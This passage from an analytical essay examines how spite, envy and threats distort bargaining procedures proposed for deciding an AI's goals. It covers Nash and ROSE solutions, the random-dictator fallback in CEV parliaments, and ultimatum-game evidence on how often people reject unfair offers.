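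That difference matters for an AI that models people accurately. If every delegate can see every other delegate's utility function, pretence is useless. But a selfish Ben who knew that the negotiation was coming could cultivate a real grudge against Ada. By his old standards, he would end up 50 units better off if the talks succeeded. He would also pass the first section's test for genuine hostility, because he would now secretly give something up to hurt her. A rule that disregarded only tactical threats would not apply to him. The AI could try to bargain for Ben as he was before he changed, which seems reasonable if he changed last month in order to win the negotiation. That approach is harder to apply to someone whose resentments came from evolution or upbringing for much the same strategic reasons.

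People without spite may do badly in bargaining. Macé and colleagues warn that if developers make an AI less spiteful, and that AI shares some human values, its competitors may offer it worse deals. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know enough about how the developers shaped the AI's preferences, or may have made commitments that do not depend on those preferences. They also think that reducing spite will matter most when the developers have failed to give the AI the goals they intended, and in that case there is less reason to mind if it gets a bad deal. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

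Their first reply does not apply to a negotiation among delegates who know one another's preferences. If Ben lost his spite the day before the negotiation, everyone would know, and his share would drop from 100 units to 50, which would be an improvement for Ada. The worry is more serious when both are spiteful and only one gives up spite. With $s = 0.5$ on both sides and a harmless fallback, Ben's share would fall from 50 units to 33.3 if he alone became selfish.

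### Rules that resist threats

Several people have looked for bargaining rules that give nobody a reason to make threats. They often start from the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which Kalai and Kalai published in 2013. Kohlberg and Neyman note that, for two players who can pay each other, it gives the same answer as Nash's threat model. Each player's value is the sum of two parts. The cooperative part is half of the largest total the players could achieve together. The competitive part comes from an imaginary fight in which each player tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's, and it is half of that difference.

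Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that this encourages people to invent nastier ways of hurting one another to improve their bargaining position. Suppose a player acquires an option that they don't care about but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. They can then demand $500 for not using it.

With more players the problem grows. Kohlberg and Neyman's general formula looks at every group a player could belong to, and asks by how much that group could be sure of beating everyone else in a fight. The player's value is the average of these amounts over groups of each size, and then over the sizes. Suppose three selfish people have 150 units to divide, all three must consent, and Ben can do 60 units of damage to either or both of the others at a single cost to himself of 20. Alone against the other two he could come out 100 ahead, with one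 ally he could come out 40 ahead, and all three together have 150. His value is

$$\frac{100 + 40 + 150}{3} \approx 96.7$$

The others get 26.7 each. His threat was worth 20 units with one potential victim and is worth 46.7 with two. Each additional person the same act could hurt adds close to 30. In a negotiation among all of humanity, one person with a credible way to hurt everyone would have an enormous claim.

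Diffractor traces the trouble to one of the conditions behind the CoCo value, that a player should never do worse for having more options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. With a steering wheel, the same driver would do worse, because the opponent would expect some swerving. It may be sensible to pay someone who cannot help doing harm, but that does not mean one should pay someone who could easily choose otherwise.

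Diffractor's tentative remedy is to count only fallbacks that the parties would really choose. Each side's action must be its best response to the other's if the talks fail, and the parties then divide the gains from there. Diffractor leaves open how to choose among several such fallbacks and how to define them for large groups. Ada and Ben have only one. A selfish Ben would not sabotage anything, so the fallback is zero for both and they split the gains evenly.

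The rule does not stop a spiteful Ben. Sabotage is his best response, since it is worth 10 to him and walking away is worth nothing, so the threat passes the test and he still gets all 100 units. A commenter on Diffractor's post points out that the rule also gives people an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, so that they would carry out the threats they want to make. The commenter does not consider this a strong objection, since the scheme may not reward honesty anyway. The objection seems stronger when people benefit from becoming more malicious.

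A more elaborate proposal, the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction), does better. It is calculated by supposing that one player moves first and gets as much as possible out of an opponent who does what is best for itself, and then averaging over who goes first. A weapon that hurts the opponent whatever the opponent does doesn't help the first mover, because it lowers the total available by as much as it lowers what the opponent could have had without giving in. In a bargaining problem, the fallback only limits how much each side can demand before the other walks away.

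If the talks cover only the 100 units, Ada and a selfish Ben could each demand at most 100, with or without his threat, and they split the units evenly. A spiteful Ben can also demand at most 100, but his pleasure in the sabotage raises the least he will accept from 33.3 units to 40. The ROSE solution is halfway between 40 and 100, so he gets 70.

| How the rule treats Ben's threat | Selfish Ben | Spiteful Ben ($s = 0.5$) |
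|---|---|---|
| No sabotage possible (Nash solution) | 50 | 66.7 |
| Threats are binding (Nash's 1953 model) | 70 | 100 |
| Only best responses count (Nash solution) | 50 | 100 |
| ROSE | 50 | 70 |

Under ROSE, the threat adds only 3.3 units to what Ben's spite would have brought him anyway, because the rule leaves out the 60 units of damage to Ada. It still counts the 10 units that the sabotage is worth to Ben, just as it would if he could earn 10 by working alone. These two cases are hard to distinguish under any rule that accepts his preferences as given. ROSE also does not reduce the 16.7 units that spite gets him without a threat.

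ROSE has other weaknesses. Ben could still gain by threatening to punish Ada only if she refused him, although his gain would depend on what he stood to get and not on how badly he could hurt her. Some bargaining problems also have more than one ROSE solution, so the parties would have to bargain over which to use.

The designers of a simulated negotiation could avoid threats more directly by declaring that if the delegates fail to agree, the AI stays off and nobody harms anybody. The delegates exist only in software, so they could not break this rule, and Ben would again get 66.7 units. But the real Ben could still sabotage Ada's work. A second suggestion in the comments on Diffractor's post is that the fallback should match what would really happen if bargaining broke down, so that the parties have reason to prefer the procedure to the alternatives. If Ben could get 100 units by threatening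 Ada in person, he would have little reason to accept a procedure that offers him 66.7. But if the designers adopt the realistic fallback to persuade him to take part, he can use his threat in the simulated negotiation too.

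## How a random-dictator fallback favours people who want to do harm

Ben's threat against Ada worked because he had the means to sabotage her project. He wouldn't need such means under the best-known proposal for bargaining over an AI's goals. Its fallback gives every party a small chance of directing the AI alone if bargaining fails, so anyone who wants to hurt other people has leverage from the chance that they will get to use the AI's full power to do it.

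### A lottery that nobody holds

The fallback comes from advice for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. According to Newberry and Ord, Bostrom suggested the parliament of moral theories in 2006 and developed it with Ord. In an ordinary vote, any theory with more than half of the delegates would decide everything. To prevent this, Bostrom added "an extra trick", as quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to make the model precise. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins.

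Newberry and Ord illustrate the effect with Kira, whose hundred delegates are choosing her dinner. Forty care only about human welfare and favour the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about both, and twenty hold that eating pork is always forbidden. Without bargaining, the pie would have a 40% chance of winning the imagined lottery, and the other sixty delegates would badly want to avoid it. The ten who care about both animals would object as strongly to the linguine with clams. Few delegates would choose the lentil curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on it.

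A majority that can no longer be sure of winning will make concessions to change the remaining ballots. Newberry and Ord expect it to keep conceding until the lottery "contains no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". Choosing the option with the most votes, instead of actually drawing a ballot, then avoids the risk of selecting something almost everyone rejects.

Newberry and Ord also wanted to stop theories with enormous stakes from taking over. Under a rival method, which multiplies each theory's stakes by its probability, a theory that equates killing an insect with killing a human could dominate a person's decisions even if she thought it very unlikely to be true. In the parliament, such a theory gets no more delegates than its probability warrants. This protection is incomplete because a delegate can still gain a great deal by favouring a result that the other delegates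 are desperate to avoid, even though caring more about the result gains it no votes.

The imagined lottery also determines the fallback. If there is no deal, each delegate votes for its own favourite and expects one delegate, chosen at random, to get its way. Newberry and Ord think "Random Dictator" is a poor name for the whole procedure, because after bargaining the winning ballot may well support a compromise. The name does fit what the delegates expect if bargaining fails. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* called this no-trade lottery "a fairly natural disagreement point".

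In 2016, Arbital's article on CEV suggested using the same parliament for people but didn't discuss the fallback. Outside CEV, *A list of core AI safety problems*, a 2023 plan by the researcher known as davidad, proposes Nash bargaining among everyone with a stake in an AI, with a random dictator as the fallback. Davidad later explained, however, that this dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements.

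### A few fanatics and two punishments

Cederborg described the danger in 2023, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The thought experiment assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so that any fault must lie in the negotiation and not in the extrapolation. The delegates hold a single vote on which successor AI to build, because separate votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A tiny number of the people are fanatics, who regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer. The negotiation then goes as follows:

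1. The fanatics' favourite option is the maximum punishment, in which the AI hurts every heretic as much as it can. Their delegates expect a lottery, so they think a vote for this option is worth casting however few they are.
2. The heretics' delegates expect the same lottery, so they see a real chance of the maximum punishment.
3. The fanatics would give up this small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
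4. The only way for the heretics' delegates to change the fanatics' votes is to support the lesser punishment themselves. If they think a small chance of the maximum is worse than a large chance of the lesser, this is the best they can do for the people they represent.
5. Most delegates vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

Some invented numbers make the fourth step clearer. Suppose fanatics are 1% of the population, and a heretic's delegate rates the future the heretics want at 1, the lesser punishment at −5 and the maximum at −1,000. Without a deal, the delegate expects

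$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01$$

so it votes for the lesser punishment. The fanatics gain too, provided that the lesser punishment is worth more than 1% as much to them as the maximum. On a scale that runs down to −1,000, the distance between 1 and −5 is tiny. As Cederborg points out, the procedure therefore treats the heretics as almost indifferent between the future they want and the lesser punishment.

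The lesser punishment can still be extreme. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates $10^{15}$ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for $10^{15}$ subjective years. The heretics' delegates would still vote for this if the AI could think of something far worse.

The maximum punishment would never happen if the heretics stuck together, because the fanatics have only 1% of the votes and would lose without a deal. The heretics' delegates make their concession to escape a lottery that nobody is going to hold. Telling the delegates that there will be no lottery would remove the fanatics' leverage, but it would also let any united majority, however narrow, do whatever it liked to everyone else. The lottery prevents that. Cederborg expects that the 51% who think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49% would back down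 at once if they were no longer certain to win.

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, although he had no full definition of it. A ban would not obviously help here, because the fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody offered them anything.

Cederborg's 2025 article, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, explains the general rule using a man called Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill wants the AI to do something slightly unpleasant to people, they will give up only something minor to change his vote, but he can ask for much more if he wants something dreadful. A person's power over the AI therefore grows with the severity of the harm they want, and the group that wants to hurt everybody else as much as possible has the greatest advantage.

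### How 1% could claim everything

Yudkowsky accepted the objection and in 2023 added a note to the Arbital article that restates it in numbers. He calls the dangerous participants "spoilants", meaning agents who sincerely want to invert other agents' utility functions, or who want things that happen to minimise those functions for some other reason, even without any ill will. Spoilants gain power when most people's utility functions have what he calls "negative skew". This means that an opponent can use some amount of resources to make things 100 units worse for them, while an ally with the same resources could make things at most 1 unit better.

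Let the best future for most people count as 1, a future in which they get nothing as 0, and the worst future as −100. If 1% of the delegates would choose the worst future, the others' fallback is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01$$

If 1% of people are hostile, the fallback is slightly worse than nothing for the other 99%, so they would concede everything the AI could do for them to avoid it. In Yudkowsky's words, the 1% "can steal the entire future". If only 0.1% are hostile, the fallback's value to the others is $0.999 - 0.1 = 0.899$, and they would concede at most about a tenth of what they could have had.

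More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the delegates are hostile and the worst future is $K$ times as bad as the best is good, the others' fallback is $(1-p) - pK$. The most they would give up is the difference between this and 1:

$$1 - \bigl[(1-p) - pK\bigr] = p(1+K)$$

A delegate who wanted the AI's resources for a harmless project would have a $K$ of zero and could ask for no more than its share of the votes. A delegate with a $K$ of 100 could ask for up to 101 times its share. The others would concede everything once that share, $p$, reached $1/(1+K)$, which is just under 1% when $K$ is 100.

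The table gives the others' fallback for several values of $p$ and $K$.

| Hostile delegates | $K = 1$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 100$ | $K = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | −9.1 | −99.1 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |

A severe enough threat can offset the small number of votes that true fanatics have. If they are ten times rarer but the worst future is ten times worse, the expected harm is almost unchanged. When the fallback is far below zero for the other delegates, hostile delegates can demand more than all the resources. The others then risk not only the stolen future Yudkowsky describes but also the outcome Cederborg describes, in which they accept a lesser punishment to avoid a worse one.

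A reviewer of Cederborg's 2023 article suggested a smaller, milder version with five people, some cake and some spanking, in which one of the five is a sadist. Each has a one-in-five chance of being dictator, so the threshold for $K$ is 4. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good, the other four would give up all the cake.

### What the calculation assumes

The result depends most on the possible harm being much larger than the possible benefit. If the worst future were only as bad as the best is good, a hostile 1% of delegates would reduce the others' fallback to 0.98 and could ask for 2% of the total value. Evolved creatures may be able to suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. An AI that designed new minds could perhaps make their happiness and suffering equally intense, which would reduce the imbalance for people who care about such minds. It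 would not help someone whose greatest fear concerns herself or her children.

A limit on how bad an outcome can be would also protect people. If nothing can be worse than −100, fanatics who make up 1% of the population cannot get the others to accept anything worse than −1. The heretics would reject a lesser punishment they rated at −90, because a 1% chance of −100 is far better. For 1% of the population to impose a terrible punishment by agreement, something about 100 times worse must be possible. For one person among eight billion, it would have to be about eight billion times worse. Cederborg considers it very safe to assume that a clever AI could think of something far worse than the lesser punishment, but this is much easier to believe for a factor of 100 than for a factor of eight billion.

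Another assumption is that delegates maximise expected utility, and so take a 1% chance of losing 100 as seriously as a certain loss of 1. If they ignored all chances of 1% or less, the fanatics would have no leverage, but neither would a small group that wanted to prevent cruelty to animals. Protecting such groups was the reason for using the parliament. Delegates who looked only at the worst possible result would do much worse, because they would treat the fallback as −100 even if the world had only one fanatic.

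Perhaps no attitude to risk avoids all these difficulties. Newberry and Ord cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid, or inconsistent in how it ranks options from one choice to the next.

The fanatics' attitude to risk also matters, because the procedure does most for people who want terrible things but are willing to compromise. Cederborg's fanatics will settle for the lesser punishment. Fanatics who insisted on the maximum or nothing would refuse every deal, and a united majority would then outvote them.

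### When the majority is not one bloc

The figure of −0.01 holds only if the other 99% agree on the best future, and in reality they would disagree. If an ordinary person thinks the futures other ordinary dictators would choose are, on average, half as good as her own favourite, her fallback is $0.99 \times 0.5 - 1.00 = -0.505$, and she is willing to accept a much worse deal.

A divided majority could also lose the actual vote. If the 99% scattered their votes evenly over 200 futures, each would get about 0.5%, and the maximum punishment would win with 1%. The delegates would not expect this, because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, regardless of which future gets the most votes. Fanatics could also divide the majority on purpose by offering to spare everyone who converts and votes to punish the rest.

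In another respect, treating the majority as one party exaggerates the fanatics' strength. The calculation gives the most that the others would concede, which may be far more than the fanatics can get. Neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord specify a bargaining rule, but *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a proposal to use the Nash solution, which maximises the product of all the delegates' gains.

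Suppose that one delegate in a hundred is hostile and that $K$ is 100. The hostile delegate would also like the AI's effort for a harmless project, and would value having all of it half as much as the worst future for everyone else. The delegate would give up a 1% chance of that future by accepting a deal, and so needs at least 2% of the effort in return. The Nash solution gives the delegate 51.5% of the effort if the other 99 delegates count as one party, but only 3% if each of them has a separate factor in the product.

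Separate factors help much less against a delegate that cares about little except harm. If it values having all the AI's effort only 2% as much as the worst future, it needs at least half of the effort to accept a deal, and the Nash solution gives it 50.5%. At 1% it needs all of the effort, and below that no harmless offer is enough, so the others must accept some punishment or go without a deal. Counting every delegate therefore does little against Cederborg's fanatics, but it protects the majority fairly well against opportunists and against the people without ill will whom Yudkowsky includes among the spoilants, since a modest share of the effort would satisfy most of them.

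This makes Yudkowsky's conclusion somewhat too general. A hostile 1% can demand the entire future, but whether it succeeds depends on the bargaining rule and on how much else it cares about. A designer who relied on the Nash product would still be betting that nobody hates others so much that they care about little else.

### Why the flaw matters less inside one head

This applies in principle to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Cederborg grants that a theory which demanded the greatest possible harm to another theory would dominate Bostrom's original parliament. But few people would give credence to both theories, since people usually find a theory plausible partly because it fits their other beliefs. None of Kira's delegates wants the others to do badly. The delegates who care only about human welfare favour the pork pie because Kira would enjoy it, and would be just as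 happy if it contained no pork.

One exception would be someone who gives 1% credence to a religious doctrine on which most of humanity deserves endless torment, and the rest to theories on which such torment is the worst thing imaginable. Her parliament would have the same structure as the one in Cederborg's story, but she would have very little power to act on the result. The worst she could do in following the doctrine might be to shun her neighbours or vote for a cruel law, so $K$ would be small. She could also decide that the parliament's recommendation was monstrous and reconsider how much she believed the doctrine.

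Nobody has selected the billions of people in a CEV negotiation for compatibility, and the AI that carries out their decision might be able to do almost anything. The same random-dictator fallback that was reasonably safe for choosing dinner is therefore dangerous here.

### Replies and follow-ups

In his note, Yudkowsky calls the problem "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random-dictator fallback. He adds that anyone who could not reliably spot it, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg's article appeared about seven years after the suggestion on Arbital. Cederborg takes this delay as evidence that such flaws are hard to see, and that someone could build an AI with a similar flaw before anybody noticed.

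Most of the 2025 replies to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* discuss how urgent the problem is and do not defend the lottery. Seth Herd, who also writes about what goals to give AI, argues that the first very capable systems will probably follow instructions instead of pursuing humanity's combined wishes, and that their builders would prefer to serve their own goals over everyone's. He would therefore study the risks of instruction-following first. Cederborg answers that this only postpones the question, because Arbital's plan already has a more limited AI come before CEV. People who controlled an instruction-following AI might still use it to build a successor that bargains on everyone's behalf, and they might have little time to check the design.

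The reviewer who proposed the cake example does not expect the final values of a real superintelligence to be anywhere near as clean and easy to analyse as this version of CEV. If that is right, the 1% calculation is unlikely to describe any actual system exactly. A messier procedure could still reward people for wanting harm, but the size of the reward would be harder to work out.

Another commenter argues that any method of combining thousands of people's values has to resolve their disagreements somehow, and that whoever chooses the method is imposing their own idea of what is good. The choice of fallback is a clear example. Bostrom's lottery gives delegates unequal bargaining power when some of them would use a win to hurt the rest, even though it looks neutral because each delegate has the same chance of deciding everything.

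## Rejected offers in ultimatum experiments

In the examples so far, Ben has been as spiteful or envious as the arithmetic required. To find out how spiteful and envious real people are, economists have most often used the ultimatum game, which reduces bargaining to a single final offer. An experimenter provides the money, the proposer suggests how to divide it, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Usually the players are anonymous to each other and play only once.

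A selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer the smallest coin. Suppose Ada offers Ben 2 euros out of 20. If he refuses, both get nothing, so he gives up 2 euros to deprive her of 18. The game is anonymous and played only once, so refusing can't get him a better offer or a useful reputation for toughness. He must care about something besides his own earnings, but we can't tell what from the refusal alone.

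*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment of this kind, in which 21 pairs divided 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered half. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of the 21 offers.

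### How often people refuse

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of the offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, also gives 40% as the usual average and adds that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

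The 16% figure understates how many people would refuse a bad offer. Most proposers expect low offers to be refused and offer something closer to half, so responders rarely face the offers they would turn down. Some experiments use the strategy method, in which responders say in advance which offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this raises the refusal rate by about 13 percentage points, perhaps because it makes people think harder about fairness.

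Refusal rates also vary widely between societies. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich (2000) ran the game with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% of the money on average, and only one of the 21 responders refused. In *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues extended the work to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter to more than half, and responders in several groups accepted nearly every offer, including low ones.

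Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers of more than half about as readily as low ones. The researchers connect this with local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt. Envy can't explain why someone would refuse 60%, and spite could explain it only if the responder weighted the proposer's loss more than 1.5 times as heavily as their own.

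A result from Fiji is even harder to reconcile with widespread spite. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, found that most of the villagers they studied on Yasawa Island accepted even offers of zero. Refusing zero costs the responder nothing and leaves the proposer with nothing, so a responder with any spite or envy should refuse.

### When the sums are large

Kirchsteiger suspected that resentment fades as the money grows, but the experiments available to him used small sums. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested much larger sums in Indian villages, the largest 1,000 times the smallest. They designed the game to encourage low offers, because otherwise they might have seen too few low offers to learn how responders react to them.

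As the sum to be split rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage of it, and responders became less likely to refuse any given percentage. The blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports that only one of 24 responders refused when the sum was largest, at about a year's income. More than a quarter still refused when it was about a month's income, where turning down a fifth of the sum means giving up about six days' earnings to punish a stranger.

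With only 24 responders at the highest level, the true refusal rate there could be as high as about 20%. But the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that refusals became rarer as sums grew. They calculate that raising the total by about half lowers the refusal rate as much as offering one more percentage point of the total. Responders thus seem to care a good deal about their share as well as the amount, and most stop refusing only when the sum is very large. This supports Kirchsteiger's version of spite over the linear one.

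### Envy, spite or anger

Both formulas from the two-party examples can account for Ben refusing 20% of the money. Each gives the lowest share he would accept at a given weight, and therefore how large the weight must be for him to refuse a particular offer.

| Offer refused | Envy weight $\alpha$ must exceed | Spite weight $s$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
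| 30% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.67 |

But Ben may be angry only because Ada tried to take advantage of him, and may not mind her having more than he does. In that case his hostility depends on her behaviour and would disappear if the same division came about in some other way.

Some experimenters have tested this by changing who makes the offer. Responders refuse much less often when they believe they are playing against a computer, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. But if nobody collects the computer's share, a spiteful or envious person has nobody to resent either, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. A random draw that divides money between two people is a cleaner test. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, found that responders would settle for less from a random draw than from a proposer who stood to gain.

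Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the human proposer but varied her alternatives. In each of four small games, she could offer an 8–2 split, with 8 for herself. Her only alternative was an even split in one game, 2–8 in another and 10–0 in a third. In the fourth, she had no alternative. *Fairness overrides reputation* reports that responders refused 8–2 far more often when the proposer had passed up an even split than when she could have kept everything. If they had cared only about the final amounts, they would have refused it equally often in every game.

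The refusal rate for the 8–2 offer was 44% when the alternative was an even split, 27% when it was 2–8, 18% when there was no alternative and 9% when it was 10–0. The 18% is probably the best guide to how many people object to the outcome itself, since a proposer with no choice has done nothing wrong. If so, more than half of those who refused when an even split was available were reacting to the proposer's choice. Some people who disliked the outcome seem to have accepted it when the alternative was the less generous 10–0.

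Levine's model, in which people respond to hostility with hostility, can fit part of this pattern, because a proposer who chooses 8–2 over 5–5 reveals more about herself than one who had no choice.

### When refusing hurts only the refuser

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps her share whatever the responder does. If Ada proposes to keep 8 and give Ben 2, and Ben refuses, he gets nothing and she still keeps 8. Neither a spiteful nor an envious Ben would refuse, because he would end up poorer and further behind. Anyone who refuses must have another motive, such as anger, pride or a wish to send a message.

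In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) offered Chinese students 2 yuan out of 10 in this game. When an experimenter was watching, 58% to 59% refused, whether or not they thought the proposer would find out. When students decided alone and believed that neither the proposer nor the experimenters could learn their choice, 31% still refused. The experiment built on 2009 work by Toshio Yamagishi and others, which also found many refusals in impunity games but protected players' anonymity less.

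An unpaid questionnaire that the same students filled in gives one reason to doubt that most refusals in ordinary ultimatum games are symbolic too. In the fully private condition, 36% said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, but 26% said they would refuse 9 out of 10. Some of the 26% may have felt uncomfortable taking more than their share, and others may not have taken a hypothetical question about such small sums seriously. Either way, not all of the 36% can have been angry about a stingy offer.

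Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, got a very different result. Their participants played 48 rounds, some under ultimatum rules and some under impunity rules, with a new random partner each round. Proposers chose between an even split and 80–20 without knowing which rules applied, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in one game than the other. Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

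If the 6.5% are people who refuse whatever the consequences, about four-fifths of the ultimatum refusals depended on the proposer losing money. Participants also reported more anger in the impunity game, where they seldom refused, and those whose facial muscles showed more frowning were no more likely to refuse. Buskens and colleagues conclude that refusals come from preferences about outcomes and fair conduct rather than a loss of self-control.

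The two results may differ because the students in Hefei each made one decision over a trivial sum, so rejecting an offer out of pride cost them little, while those in the later experiment had many rounds to notice that such rejections lost them money and changed nothing. The repeated experiment seems the better guide to settled preferences. However, its results can't be used to distinguish envy from revenge, because both require the other person to actually lose something.

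### Fair and unfair refusers

How people divide money when the other player can't refuse can also show why they reject low offers. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) had people play both an ultimatum game and a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Someone who refuses low offers because they are unfair should divide the money fairly as dictator, while someone who refuses them only because they leave her with less than the other player has no reason to share.

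The first sample was 754 adults, representative of a Spanish city, whom interviewers visited at home. The second was 623 first-year university students in a laboratory. In each game the players divided 20 euros, although only one participant in ten was actually paid. The table shows how many people refused every unequal offer, including 8 euros out of 20, and how those people behaved in the dictator game.

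| | City adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Refused every unequal offer | 45% | 19% |
| Of these, gave half as dictator | 70% | 72% |
| Of these, gave nothing as dictator | 17% | 15% |

Most of those who refused therefore followed the rule they were enforcing. About 8% of the adults and 3% of the students demanded half and gave nothing. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call this combination an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite, since a merely selfish person would have taken the 8 euros.

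In the terms used here, though, the combination fits envy just as well. An envious person who feels no guilt would willingly keep all 20 euros, because her envy stops once she is ahead. A test for spite would have to check whether she would pay to reduce the earnings of someone who already had less than she did. The strategy method may also have inflated the number of refusals, so 8% and 3% are better read as upper estimates of spite in these two samples.

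A study in Tokyo arrived at a much higher figure by using a different definition. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, tested 453 non-student adults. When the sum to be split was 1,500 yen, 263 of them refused at least one offer of 500 yen or less. Of these, 144 would also pay to punish someone who had treated a stranger unfairly. Yamagishi and colleagues class the other 119, who would not, as spiteful, which is 26% of the whole sample.

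The 119 did behave more selfishly than average in seven other games, and they expected more satisfaction than the other refusers did from exploiting a partner who cooperated with them. But a person can resent being cheated without wanting to spend money on policing strangers. Yamagishi and colleagues found that the left caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in reward, was larger in this group. They suggest that its members enjoy watching the other person suffer. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the size of a brain region is weak evidence about what someone enjoys.

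Refusing an unfair offer is no sign of unusual kindness either. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with a record of extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group.

### Estimates of the weights

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) derived a rough distribution of envy from ultimatum results, in which 30% of people have an $\alpha$ of zero, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4. With this distribution, 70% of people would reject an offer of 20%, but only 10% would reject an offer of 40%. The Spanish samples look more envious, since 45% of the adults and 19% of the students refused 40%, which requires an $\alpha$ above 2.

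These figures count every refusal as envy, but the experiment with four versions of the 8–2 offer shows that this can be very misleading. Anyone who refuses 2 out of 10 should have an $\alpha$ above one third. By that test, 44% of the responders were this envious when the proposer could have split the money evenly, but only 18% of the same people were when she had no choice but to offer 2. If the lower figure is nearer the truth, Fehr and Schmidt's distribution greatly overstates pure envy, though it may still predict quite well how often people refuse offers from a proposer who could have been fairer.

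Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, measured envy and guilt in individuals and then had the same people play other games. The measurements predicted the behaviour of the group reasonably well, but that of each individual less well. This matters for a system that would have to give every person a delegate, because a weight for envy or guilt estimated from one game may not describe the same person in another.

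Levine estimates spite. He sorts people into three groups by their coefficient on the other player's income: 20% have −0.9, 52% have −0.22, and 28%, who are mildly altruistic, have +0.29. The weight a person actually uses is an average of the two players' coefficients, with his own counting a little more than twice as much as his opponent's. If Ada is selfish, with a coefficient of zero, Ben would have a spite weight of 0.62 if he belonged to the most spiteful group and 0.15 if he belonged to the middle group.

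With a harmless fallback, the Nash solution would give the first Ben 69 of the 100 units, the second about 57, and an altruistic Ben 37.5. The spite weight of 0.5 in the earlier examples is high for most people but lower than Levine's estimate for a fifth of them.

Two people from the most spiteful group would each have a weight of 0.9 against the other, which still leaves room for a deal. But Levine, like Kirchsteiger, assumes that every weight is below 1, so the data could not have revealed a pair who were unable to agree.

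### From a few euros to a shared AI

Ultimatum experiments leave little doubt that many people will give up money to stop someone else from profiting at their expense. Any theory of human bargaining that ignores this will predict offers that people refuse. But much of this behaviour may not carry over to what Ben's delegate would ask of a shared AI.

Ben would have less reason to be angry about a proposer's choice if a formula produced the deal and nobody had tried to cheat him. Some anger might remain, because delegates who can see one another's preferences would know who would have cheated if they could. Concern about how one looks to others should also matter less in a simulation. In the impunity experiment in Hefei, real privacy cut refusals nearly in half. And if Ben's resentment fades as the sums grow, as it did for most people in the Indian villages, he should be easier to satisfy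 when an AI has a great deal to offer.

The experiments could also make people look less dangerous than they are. Ada has nothing at stake, so the worst Ben can do is send her home without a windfall. His choice doesn't show whether he would want her hurt if he had the means. The game is also anonymous, so Ben can't tell whether Ada belongs to a group he hates or once wronged him. It therefore leaves out group hatred and vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues consider more common than general spite.

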